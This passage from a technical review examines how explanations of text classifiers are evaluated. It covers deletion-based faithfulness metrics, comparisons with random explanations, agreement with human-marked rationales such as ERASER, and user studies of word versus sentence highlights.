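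The shape of the removed area matters too. Song and colleagues removed half of each photograph in a set of bird pictures, either as scattered pixels or as one rectangle, both chosen at random without any information about the model. Retrained networks were 71.0% accurate with the scattered pixels missing and 28.2% with the rectangle missing. A sentence is also a continuous block, so ROAR might favour sentence-level explanations in the same way, although this experiment didn't include text. A fair baseline for sentence-level explanations would remove random sentences instead of random words.

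### Deletion methods on deletion tests

Some explanation methods closely resemble the deletion tests used to evaluate them. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) points out that a deletion test on one token (k = 1) is the same calculation as leave-one-out. Leave-one-out therefore gets the highest possible comprehensiveness on that test by definition, as long as the test removes tokens in the same way. The test then measures how closely other methods agree with leave-one-out.

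With a larger k, a method can search for the selection that scores best on the test. Hase and colleagues' Parallel Local Search starts from ten random selections and repeatedly swaps selected tokens for unselected ones, keeping a swap only if it improves the score. With a budget of 1,000 classifier runs, it beat LIME by up to 12.9 points on sufficiency and 20.8 on comprehensiveness. On short SST-2 texts, where the researchers could check every selection, it found the best possible sufficiency.

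Even choosing the best of 1,000 random selections beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. This shows how much a method gains from using the test score to make its selection. Hase and colleagues consider such searches appropriate after Counterfactual Training, because the classifier's scores on incomplete text are then meaningful. That is reasonable if the goal is to find a sufficient extract, but a high sufficiency score is not independent evidence that the search works, since the search chose the extract for that score.

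LIME has a milder version of the same advantage over gradient methods. In these experiments, LIME and the deletion test both removed tokens with an attention mask, while Integrated Gradients removed none. One precaution is to test explanations with a different removal method from the one used to produce them.

### ICE: comparison with random explanations

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, published in March 2026, compare each explanation with random ones that undergo the same removal. If the damage affects both equally, it should largely cancel out. For each text, the test works as follows:

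1. Keep the top 20% of tokens and remove the rest.
2. Calculate how much of the prediction survives: (f(kept text) − f(empty text)) / (f(x) − f(empty text)).
3. Repeat this for 50 random selections with the same number of tokens.
4. Count how many of them the explanation beats. This share is its win rate, and about 50% is chance.

In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.50 for an empty text and 0.72 for "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone, so these two words retain 0.22 of the full text's 0.28 increase over the empty text, or 79%. If this percentage is higher than those for 46 of the 50 random selections, the win rate is 92%.

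The randomization test then estimates how often a random selection would do at least as well. Its p-value is (1 + the number of random selections that do so) / 51. In the example, the p-value is 5/51, or about 0.10, so even a 92% win rate is fairly weak evidence for a single text. The averages are more reliable because they cover 500 texts per dataset.

Basu and Chakraborty removed tokens either by deletion or by retrieval infill, which replaces the removed tokens with passages from other texts in the dataset, leaving out words that clearly indicate a label. They tested attention and gradient scores on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows win rates for attention, with deletion first and infill second. AG News is a set of news items sorted by topic, and e-SNLI is a version of SNLI.

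| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
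| Mistral | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

The largest gap between deletion and infill scores is 44 percentage points, for attention with Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI. Attention scores 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with infill, while gradients score 83.7% and 83.4%. The removal method therefore determines whether the two look about equally good in a benchmark or gradients look clearly better.

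That case is exceptional, however. On the three datasets of short texts, deletion gave the higher win rate in 14 of 21 cases, but the median difference was only 1.7 points. Without Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the mean difference would fall from 4.6 points to 2.7.

On the long IMDB reviews, the pattern reversed for four of the seven models, with infill giving higher win rates than deletion. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it severely, while infill preserves its length. If the model can use little of what remains, real and random selections should do about equally well, moving the win rate towards 50%. Llama 3.1's results fit this explanation, with a win rate of 52.5% for deletion and 75.3% for infill. But three models showed no reversal, so text length can't be the whole explanation.

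Basu and Chakraborty report that explanations beat random ones less than half the time in 18 of 56 English deletion tests. Gradients account for 14 of these 18. In "gorgeous, witty, seductive", for example, the gradient method ranked "a" highest for Llama 3.1 and did worse than every random selection. Half of the 18 win rates are above 45%, though, which may be too close to chance to count as worse than random.

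Results in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic also varied by removal method. With Llama 3.1, attention's win rate in Arabic fell from 63.4% with deletion to 44.8% with infill, while in French it stayed at about 81%. Results also depended on the share of tokens kept. With GPT-2 on German text, gradients beat attention 54.5% to 47.2% when the test kept 10% of the tokens, but lost 66.6% to 42.0% when it kept half.

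No removal method is best for every model. Mask tokens were among the best options for BERT and RoBERTa but failed with GPT-2, which, unlike BERT, did not learn to handle them in its original training. On 100 SST-2 texts, attention's win rate with GPT-2 fell from 59.8% with deletion to about 13% with two kinds of placeholder.

Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both deletion and infill results and trusting them more when the two results agree, as they do for Qwen on e-SNLI. This is sensible, but both versions test whether the selected text is sufficient, so agreement doesn't show that the model needed that text.

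The random comparison would also be harder to use with sentences. If an explanation selects one of the four sentences in the example review, a quarter of the random selections will be the same sentence. Even the best explanation can't have a win rate much above 75% or a p-value much below 0.25. Selecting two of ten sentences gives 45 possible pairs, enough for a more useful test.

### Which metrics detect random explanations

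Comparing real explanations with random ones can also test the metrics. Chan and colleagues measured how often each of six metrics gave a real explanation a better score than a random one, a rate they call diagnosticity. The real explanations came from LIME, leave-one-out, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. They used 8,000 pairs of explanations for each classifier and dataset. The table shows averages over SST, IMDB and AG News.

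| Metric | BERT | CNN | Average classifier runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity: do more important tokens go with higher class scores as tokens are added? | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87.1 |
| Correlation between token scores and the effect of removing each token | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87.1 |
| Share of tokens deleted before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
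| Does deleting the top token change the label? | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The last metric did so badly because deleting one token rarely changes the label. Most pairs were ties, and a tie counted as a failure. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which detected random explanations best on average and needed few runs.

Their method assumes that real explanations are nearly always more faithful than random ones. When that assumption is wrong, a good metric could score lower for correctly preferring a random explanation. They prove that if the assumption is wrong for at most a share ε of pairs, the measured diagnosticity is off by at most ε. With ε at 5%, the error would be small. But if real explanations are worse than random ones as often as the ICE results suggest, the possible error is larger than the differences between the top five metrics.

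Zhao and Aletras got much lower results from a similar test on four datasets. Ordinary comprehensiveness rated the real explanation higher only 39.4% of the time, compared with 52.9% for the soft version. For sufficiency, the figures were 34.9% for the ordinary version and 46.2% for the soft one. The soft metrics did better on average, but not on every dataset.

On SST with BERT, comprehensiveness had a diagnosticity of 40.9% in Zhao and Aletras's study and 75.4% in the study by Chan and colleagues. One possible reason is that Zhao and Aletras didn't include LIME or leave-one-out, which have an advantage on deletion tests. They also counted every rise in the class score after deletion as zero, which can create ties. A metric's diagnosticity therefore depends on which explanations are tested and how the metric is calculated.

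### When metrics rank explanations in opposite orders

Better removal methods would not make all metrics agree. In November 2026, Shanklin and colleagues proved that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third metric, infidelity, can each reverse another's ranking of the same two explanations. Infidelity measures how accurately the attribution scores predict changes in the class score. If the test deletes one unit at a time, it is the average of:

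(attribution score of the unit − fall in the class score when it is deleted)²

Lower values are better. The example review shows how a reversal can happen. As before, suppose its negative score is 0.90, and falls to 0.60 without S2 and 0.70 without S4. The score is 0.88 for S2 alone and 0.96 for S4 alone, since "Avoid it" is clearer without the praise for the cast. Deleting S1 or S3 from the full review doesn't change the score. Explanation A assigns 0.90 to S2 and zero to the other sentences. Explanation B assigns 0.25 to S2, 0.30 to S4 and zero to the others.

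| Explanation | Top sentence | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | S2 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.100 |
| B | S4 | 0.20 | −0.06 | 0.003 |

A scores better on comprehensiveness because the classifier's confidence falls more without S2. B scores better on sufficiency because the classifier is more confident when given S4 alone. B also does better on infidelity because its scores are close to the actual falls of 0.30 and 0.20.

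The proof by Shanklin and colleagues uses four features and three explanations, and each explanation ranks first on a different metric. In their example, adding a feature never lowers the class score, so the reversals in ranking don't require an unusual classifier.

They argue that these metrics test different claims. Selecting a sentence could mean that the classifier needed it for the prediction or that it was enough for the prediction by itself, and a set of scores could be a forecast of what happens when the text changes. Faithfulness requires the claim to be accurate but doesn't determine which claim the explanation makes, so that choice has to depend on how people will use the explanation. Someone who wants to know which sentence to remove from a rejected post has reason to prefer comprehensiveness, while sufficiency is more relevant to a reader who wants a short extract that supports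 the same label.

Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the notices in which US lenders must give the main reasons for refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points each to the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting an error in either of the first two factors would remove all 4 points. An applicant looking for errors would need to know this, while someone dividing responsibility for the score might prefer the Shapley values. The purpose of the explanation doesn't always settle which method to use, because when either of two factors is enough for the full penalty, removing each one separately shows no effect.

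Chan and colleagues instead treat metrics as measuring the same quality more or less well, and recommend always using comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They argue convincingly against metrics that rarely distinguish between explanations, such as the test of the single top token. The unfamiliar input that deletion creates is also a measurement problem, whatever the explanation is for. But the two recommended metrics can rank explanations in opposite orders, and a difference of about three points in detecting random scores is not a good reason to choose one over the other. Benchmark designers should first decide which claim to test, then use evidence about measurement quality to choose how to test it.

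## Human judgement as the ground truth

Deletion tests measure explanations against the classifier's output, while other benchmarks use people as the standard. Some have annotators mark the evidence in a text and measure how closely an explanation matches their marks. Others have people do a task with the help of the explanation, such as deciding whether a review is positive, and measure how well they do. *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (2026) does both. It compares extracted text with marked words and asks people to work out a post's category from the extracts.

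### ERASER's seven datasets

ERASER, the source of the usual comprehensiveness and sufficiency measures, is also a collection of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence. The table shows the average length of the texts and marked passages, the share of the training text that was marked, and the agreement between annotators (Cohen's kappa).

| Dataset and task | Tokens per text | Tokens per marked passage | Share marked | Kappa |
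|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference: results of medical trials | 4,761 | 39.3 | 1.3% | Not measured |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions | 3,583 | 110.2 | 6.6% | 0.62 |
| Film reviews: sentiment | 774 | 7.7 | 9.4% | 0.71 |
| FEVER: fact-checking | 327 | 31.3 | 20.0% | 0.85 |
| MultiRC: reading comprehension | 303 | 21.5 | 17.4% | 0.73 |
| CoS-E: common-sense questions | 28 | 7.4 | 26.6% | 0.62 |
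| e-SNLI: relationship between two sentences | 16 | 1.8 | 27.3% | 0.74 |

The marks in FEVER and MultiRC are whole sentences, and those in Evidence Inference and BoolQ are usually a sentence or longer. The marks in the other three datasets are single words or short phrases.

Some of these high kappas overstate the agreement between annotators. For film reviews, BoolQ and e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own marks. Only two people marked each film review in this check, so a majority presumably means that both marked the token. On average, 31% of the tokens an annotator marked were not in the majority vote, which suggests that the other annotator had not marked them. The FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents.

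The instructions also affect what annotators mark. In e-SNLI, annotators had to mark words in both sentences if the sentences contradicted each other, but could mark words only in the second sentence if the relationship was neutral. The original annotators of the film reviews did not have to mark all the evidence, and in one set of reviews they marked 7.5% of the text. When DeYoung and colleagues asked for all the evidence in a set of 50 reviews, annotators marked 19.1% of the text. An explanation can therefore lose points for including real evidence that nobody marked.

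Agreement can be lower on subjective tasks. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two hate speech datasets, one in English and one in Portuguese. Agreement on the marked words was 0.49 and 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When annotators disagree, benchmark designers have to decide how to combine their marks. They can keep the words that most annotators marked, keep every word that anyone marked, or give each word a "soft" value equal to the share of annotators who marked it.

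Muscato and colleagues trained classifiers to attend to the marked words and compared these options. With one training method, soft marks matched human evidence best in English (token F1 of 0.681, against 0.651 for majority marks), but majority marks did better in Portuguese (0.745 against 0.655). The researchers used a single random seed, and the versions also differed in labels and loss functions, so the smaller gap, in English, may mean little.

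### Three measures of overlap

Suppose annotators mark five words in the example review, "makes no sense" and "Avoid it", and an explanation selects "excellent", "no sense" and "Avoid", perhaps because the method ignores the signs of its scores.

Token F1 combines precision, the share of selected tokens that people marked, with recall, the share of marked tokens that the explanation selected:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

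Three of the four selected words are correct, so precision is 0.75. They cover three of the five marked words, so recall is 0.60, and F1 is 0.67.

Overlap-based F1 counts passages instead of tokens. Two passages match if their Jaccard overlap, measured in tokens, is above 0.5. "No sense" matches "makes no sense" because their overlap is 2/3, but "Avoid" does not match "Avoid it" because their overlap is exactly 1/2. One of the three selected passages is correct and one of the two marked passages is found, which gives an F1 of 0.40. If the explanation had also selected "it", overlap-based F1 would have doubled to 0.80, while token F1 would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.80.

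The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) is calculated from scores, so it doesn't require choosing k. It is commonly calculated by going down the ranking and averaging the precision at each marked token. If the ranking begins "Avoid", "sense", "excellent", "no", "makes", "it", the precisions at the marked tokens are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6, and the average is 0.88. Random scores would average about 0.33 on this review. In long texts, they average close to the share of tokens that people marked.

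### How the unit of the marks changes the winner

The result of comparing the same four-word explanation with a sentence-level explanation that selects S2 and S4 depends on whether annotators marked words or sentences, and on which unit the benchmark counts.

| What people marked | What the benchmark counts | F1 of the word explanation | F1 of the sentence explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "makes no sense" and "Avoid it" | Words | 0.67 | 0.59 |
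| All of S2 and S4 | Words | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Any sentence with a marked word | Sentences | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the sentence explanation contains all the evidence but also seven unmarked words. In the second, the word explanation contains only three of the 12 marked words. In the last, the word explanation includes all of S1 because of the word "excellent".

Converting sentence scores to token scores causes a similar problem. If every word gets the score of its sentence, the ten words of S2 tie, although people marked only three of them. Even the best possible order of the sentences would give a PR-AUC of only 0.65.

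Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, found such a reversal using a measure of faithfulness instead of human marks. The measure replaces each unit with a placeholder and checks whether the class probability moves in the direction that the unit's score predicts, giving more weight to high-ranked units. On film reviews with BERT, Integrated Gradients scored higher than LIME when the units were tokens (0.062 to 0.011), but LIME scored slightly higher when the researchers averaged the token scores in each sentence (0.063 to 0.053). With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, Integrated Gradients scored higher for both tokens and sentences. The test set had only about 84 reviews, so the reversal is weak evidence about these two methods, but it shows that converting token scores to sentence scores can be enough to change which method ranks higher.

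### ERASER's own results

DeYoung and colleagues tested several models that select their own evidence. They trained one, the selector of Lei and colleagues, both with human marks and with labels alone. Another was a pipeline in which one BERT model learns from the marks to pick sentences and a second classifies the text from those sentences. For CoS-E and e-SNLI, the pipeline picked tokens instead. The table shows overlap-based F1 first and token F1 second.

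| Dataset | Selector trained with marks | Selector trained with labels alone | BERT pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.455 / 0.468 |
| BoolQ | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.052 / 0.134 |
| Film reviews | 0.124 / 0.285 | 0.012 / 0.322 | 0.075 / 0.145 |
| FEVER | 0.218 / 0.234 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.835 / 0.812 |
| MultiRC | 0.271 / 0.456 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.416 / 0.412 |
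| CoS-E | 0.255 / 0.331 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.389 / 0.519 |
| e-SNLI | 0.693 / 0.692 | 0.261 / 0.379 | 0.704 / 0.701 |

The pipeline did far better than the selector on FEVER, where people marked sentences, and worse on film reviews, where they marked phrases. This fits the example above, though the datasets differ in other ways. On MultiRC, each model does better on one of the two measures.

A model could classify well without selecting the text people had marked. On film reviews, the selector trained with labels alone had the best classification score (0.920), although its overlap-based F1 was 0.012.

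For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues used PR-AUC to measure agreement with the annotators. On film reviews, attention weights scored 0.417, gradients 0.385, LIME 0.280 and random scores 0.259. LIME ranked first on the same reviews in both deletion measures, so the ranking depends on whether explanations are judged against the classifier's behaviour or the annotators' choices. DeYoung and colleagues take this to suggest that attention can be plausible without being faithful.

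Attention had the highest PR-AUC on five of the seven datasets, but two of those results look suspicious. On Evidence Inference and BoolQ, attention scored 0.506 and 0.525, while gradients and LIME scored 0.07 or less, no better than random scores. The way the area was calculated could explain this gap. If a method gives every token the same score, a common formula that joins the ends of the curve with a straight line gives an area of (1 + share of tokens marked) / 2. That is about 0.51 for Evidence Inference and 0.53 for BoolQ, close to the published figures. This explanation is a guess, but nearly uniform attention would also fit the poor performance of both classifiers.

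### Evidence that no person would mark

The main objection to human marks is that a classifier may use something no person would regard as evidence. For example, a faithful explanation of the newsgroup classifier would highlight the header word "Posting" and score badly against those marks.

Mohseni and Ragan (2018) present a small benchmark of words marked by experts in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) object that a mismatch between an explanation and the marked words could mean that the explanation is poor, but also that the classifier is inaccurate or reasons differently from people.

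Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, ran deletion tests on human marks to find out whether classifiers rely on the text people mark. They used six datasets, four of them from ERASER, and several kinds of classifier. The marks often scored poorly. With RoBERTa, the most accurate classifier, deleting the marked text lowered the class probability by only 0.3 to 0.5 on average. On five of the six datasets, the marked text alone was also less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler classifiers.

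In two cases, the annotator left out relevant text. An annotator checking the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997 marked the release date but not the album's title. When the classifier was given only the marked text, its probability fell by 0.995. In a Wikipedia comment, an annotator marked one insult and missed another, so deleting the marked one lowered the probability by only 0.001.

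In a third case, an annotator reasonably marked "sits" and "laying" to show that two sentences about a man on a couch contradict each other. Reducing the input to those two words lowered the classifier's probability by 0.998. The classifier may not have learned the contrast, or the two-word input may have been too unfamiliar for it to handle.

Some labels have no evidence to mark. For example, annotators looking for personal attacks usually marked nothing in harmless comments. The classifier predicted "no attack" for an empty text, so an empty selection appeared perfectly sufficient. Carton and colleagues correct for this by measuring sufficiency relative to an empty text, as ICE later did. After the correction, the marks for harmless comments scored barely better than no marks.

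For each text, Mylonas and colleagues tried many ways of turning BERT's attention into token scores and kept the one with the best faithfulness score. On abstracts about cancer biology, this raised average faithfulness from 0.239 to 0.349 but lowered PR-AUC against human marks from 0.554 to 0.511. On film reviews, both scores rose. Making explanations more faithful can therefore move them towards or away from human judgement, depending on the data.

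### Expert marks in cancer reports

Classifiers might rely more on text marked by experts. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, using 99,125 rationales from cancer pathology reports. The classifiers had to identify which of 69 sites in the body a cancer began in. Cancer data specialists had marked the supporting text, which averaged about 14 words, or about 4% of a report.

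The researchers trained two versions of a medical language model, one with an extra attention mechanism for phrases. They tried adding the rationales to the training data as separate short texts, training on rationales alone, and training on reports with the rationales removed. The table shows accuracy and F1 on full reports, with F1 averaged over the sites.

| Training data | Basic model | Model with phrase attention |
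|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 0.885 / 0.567 | 0.900 / 0.597 |
| Reports and all 96,679 training rationales | 0.888 / 0.571 | 0.904 / 0.617 |
| Reports and the 94,176 rationales that passed a mild sufficiency test | 0.890 / 0.586 | 0.904 / 0.620 |
| Reports and the 80,950 that passed a strict one | 0.888 / 0.580 | 0.904 / 0.610 |
| Reports and 96,679 more reports | 0.903 / 0.611 | 0.908 / 0.625 |
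| Rationales alone | 0.801 / 0.437 | 0.780 / 0.426 |
| Reports without their rationales | 0.881 / 0.553 | 0.900 / 0.579 |

Removing the experts' evidence from the training reports had almost no effect on accuracy. F1 fell by 0.014 to 0.018, which suggests that the rationales mattered slightly more for rare cancers. Pathology reports probably repeat the relevant information in several places, so a classifier can learn from text that the specialists did not mark. The poor results for rationales alone are harder to interpret, because those models trained on short extracts but had to classify full reports.

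Adding rationales to the training data helped a little, but adding the same number of reports helped more. Choosing rationales by their sufficiency made no consistent difference. The strict test kept only rationales for which the predicted site lost less than 0.183 of its probability, yet it gave a lower F1 than the mild test with both models. Small numbers of rationales had erratic effects. For thyroid cancer, adding 100, 500 or 1,000 rationales for each of ten common sites changed the second model's F1 from 0.307 to 0.180, 0.313 and 0.152 respectively.

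Training on both reports and rationales increased the second model's attention to the kind of text that experts mark, but training on additional reports had a similar effect on one of its two attention mechanisms. The experts marked text only when they disagreed with an automatic coding system's top suggestion, so the sample may also contain unusually difficult reports.

### What marks can still measure

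A defender of human marks can accept all this and still argue that the marks measure how useful an explanation is to readers. A moderator who removes a post needs to point to the offensive words, and a specialist checking a cancer code needs to find the diagnosis quickly. An explanation that highlights a message header helps neither of them, even if it is faithful.

This is a good reason to report agreement with human marks, as long as nobody presents it as faithfulness. The same applies to comparisons of human rationales with language models' self-explanations. But agreement with marks is only an indirect measure of usefulness. Schlegel and colleagues point out that someone might read an explanation of why a claim is misleading, find it both plausible and faithful, and still share the claim on social media. A more direct test is to give people the explanation and see what they do.

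### Do highlights help people classify texts?

Zafar and colleagues compared token and sentence explanations by recruiting people through a crowdsourcing site and randomly assigning them to see texts with no highlights, highlighted words or highlighted sentences. Each person classified 50 texts, either IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, or extracts from Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. The highlights came from SHAP explanations of a BERT classifier.

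Both kinds of explanation highlighted the top 10% of the text. If a sentence was too long for this limit, the researchers highlighted only part of it. This made the comparison fairer, but some people saw incomplete sentence highlights. The times in the table are for all 50 texts.

| Highlights | Film reviews: accuracy | Film reviews: seconds | Wikipedia: accuracy | Wikipedia: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
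| None | 0.87 | 2,111 | 0.62 | 2,292 |
| Words | 0.80 | 2,084 | 0.61 | 3,134 |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 2,104 | 0.65 | 2,047 |

On film reviews, people did best without any explanation. Zafar and colleagues suggest that highlights help only when the task is difficult, as it was with the Wikipedia articles.

Sentence highlights led to higher accuracy than word highlights on both datasets, but neither difference was statistically significant. The p-values were 0.03 for film reviews and 0.10 for Wikipedia, and the researchers had lowered the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.017 because they compared three groups with each other. On Wikipedia, the overall test for a difference among the three groups was not significant either (p = 0.19). Zafar and colleagues nevertheless describe sentence explanations as significantly more effective in their summary.

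The evidence is probably weaker than these p-values suggest. The tests used 2,150 answers for film reviews and 1,950 for Wikipedia, but each person gave 50, so each group had only 12 to 15 people. Answers from the same person are not independent. In the group of 13 people who saw highlighted words in film reviews, one person guessing at random would have lowered the group's accuracy by almost 0.03, which is most of the 0.04 gap. The researchers reviewed the quality of the answers, however, which reduces this risk.

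The study also combined accuracy and speed into one measure, the estimated amount of information about the correct label that people provided per second. On Wikipedia, this was 0.0018 bits with sentence highlights and 0.0007 with word highlights, a gain of more than 150%. But the standard deviations were 0.0017 and 0.0012, both larger than the difference. The study therefore offers some support for sentence highlights over word highlights, and fairly good evidence that word highlights can make an easy task harder.

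Words did better than sentences in the same study's deletion test, but this doesn't contradict the results with people. Deleting scattered words can efficiently change a classifier's output even if those words are hard to read.

### Three tasks for nine methods

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested more methods and more uses of explanations. Their classifiers were convolutional networks that sorted Amazon reviews by sentiment, and abstracts of scientific papers into computer science, mathematics and physics. People did three tasks:

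- **Choose the better classifier.** People saw the same text with highlights from a good classifier and a worse one, and said which was more reasonable.
- **Guess the predicted class.** They saw only the top three pieces of evidence for a confident prediction and guessed the class of the text.
- **Guess the true class.** They saw an uncertain prediction with its probabilities and the top three pieces of evidence for and against it. They had to work out the correct class without seeing the text.

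Each task used 100 texts per dataset, half of them classified correctly. Correct answers scored 1 if confident and 0.5 if unsure, while wrong answers scored -1 if confident and -0.5 if unsure. Three crowdworkers answered each question about Amazon reviews, and one person who had or was studying for a relevant degree answered each question about abstracts.

Some methods selected single words, and others selected n-grams (here, runs of two to four words). Grad-CAM-Text uses gradients to find the n-grams that most affected the network, and the decision-tree method extracts n-grams from simpler models that imitate the network's final layers. The table shows the average scores, first for Amazon reviews and then for abstracts.

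| Method | Choose the better classifier | Guess the predicted class | Guess the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 / −0.11 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| Random n-grams | 0.02 / −0.12 | 0.12 / 0.29 | −0.01 / 0.02 |
| LIME, words | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.02 / −0.02 |
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, words | 0.00 / −0.03 | 0.13 / 0.26 | −0.02 / −0.06 |
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, n-grams | −0.07 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.17 |
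| DeepLift, words | 0.04 / 0.07 | 0.21 / 0.26 | −0.03 / −0.08 |
| DeepLift, n-grams | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.23 / 0.38 | 0.05 / 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text, n-grams | 0.07 / −0.03 | 0.65 / 0.53 | 0.05 / 0.06 |
| Decision trees, n-grams | −0.05 / −0.13 | 0.64 / 0.51 | 0.10 / −0.11 |

No method helped much in choosing the better classifier. On Amazon reviews, the best method's score was not significantly different from that of random highlights, and the crowdworkers hardly agreed with each other (a kappa of about 0.05). When two explanations were about equally good, people tended to prefer the one with more highlighted text. They also disliked fragments that ran across the end of a sentence.

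Random selection, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) and DeepLift each had a word version and an n-gram version. People always guessed the predicted class better with the n-gram version. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend showing words in context when using LRP or DeepLift. However, three n-grams contain six to 12 words, so people also saw at least twice as much text. The extra text alone probably explains why random selection improved from 0.07 to 0.29 on abstracts. LIME had the highest score with only three words, so the choice of words can matter more than the size of the unit.

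### Guessing the prediction or the truth

LIME helped people guess the predicted class more than any other method did, but it barely helped them guess the true class. The two tasks differ in several ways, including the classifier's confidence and whether people saw evidence against the prediction. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think LIME found convincing evidence for both sides, which left people undecided. But even if the tasks were alike in these ways, different explanations would do well on each.

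The misclassified review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" shows why. Highlighting "handsome" helps people guess the classifier's output but misleads them about the review, while highlighting "unfulfilling" does the opposite. Asking people for the true label therefore has the same drawback as a deletion test on the true class. Zafar and colleagues asked for the true label, and argue that asking for the classifier's output instead would make little difference when classifiers are nearly always right, as theirs were.

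Having people guess the model's prediction comes closer to testing faithfulness, but doesn't fully test it. A selector that passes on only the word "nice" from a mixed review would do well without revealing how it reached its decision.

Guessing the true label is the better test if people will use explanations to catch errors, but every method had a negative average score when the classifier was wrong. This is probably because people could see the predicted class and tended to follow it. On the abstracts, the best real method scored −0.26 in these cases, and random n-grams scored −0.25.

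Explanations sometimes revealed a mistake. The classifier gave one computer science abstract a probability of 0.48 for physics and only 0.07 for computer science. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation listed "armed bandit settings with" and "derive policy gradients" among the evidence for physics. These phrases come from machine learning, and the person who saw them confidently chose computer science. The explanation would have failed a test in which people guess the predicted class, because it made the prediction look wrong.

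## Ground truth built from labels

Marking evidence by hand is slow, and annotators mark what they would use themselves, which may not be what the classifier used. Researchers can instead build test texts in which they already know where the evidence is. For example, if they join a sentence from a positive review to one from a negative review, an explanation of the label "negative" should highlight the sentence from the negative review.

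This approach assumes that the classifier relies on the text the labels point to, instead of using annotators. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to using correct labels in tests of faithfulness therefore still applies, unless the researchers can check that assumption. Four benchmarks built this way differ mainly in how well they check it.

### Hybrid documents

Poerner and colleagues made hybrid documents from posts in 20 internet newsgroups, which the classifier sorts by topic, and from Yelp reviews, which it sorts into positive and negative. The test works as follows:

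1. Train a classifier on ordinary posts or reviews.
2. Split the test texts into sentences, shuffle them and join them ten at a time.
3. Let the classifier label each hybrid document.
4. Find the word that the explanation method scores highest for the predicted class.
5. Award a hit if that word comes from a text with the predicted label.

If the classifier labels a hybrid document "electronics" and two of its ten sentences come from electronics posts, the top word has to be in one of those two. The researchers left out documents whose predicted label matched none of their ten sentences, which was 14% to 20% of the newsgroup documents and almost none of the Yelp ones. Unlike a deletion test, this method leaves every sentence intact, although the document as a whole makes no sense.

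A randomly chosen word gets a hit about 20% of the time on newsgroups and about 70% of the time on Yelp. The Yelp rate is so high because there are only two labels, so one of them usually has a majority among the ten sentences, and the classifier tends to predict that one. Even if positive and negative sentences were equally common overall, the majority label would cover 62% of the ten sentences on average.

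Poerner and colleagues tested five kinds of network, four of them recurrent or partly recurrent and one convolutional. The table shows the share of hits, averaged over all five networks. The last column shows how often the top word was one a person had marked in an ordinary newsgroup post.

| Method | Yelp hybrids | Newsgroup hybrids | Human-marked posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE, using numerical scores | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
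| LIMSSE, using only labels | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| DeepLift | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Gradient times input | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
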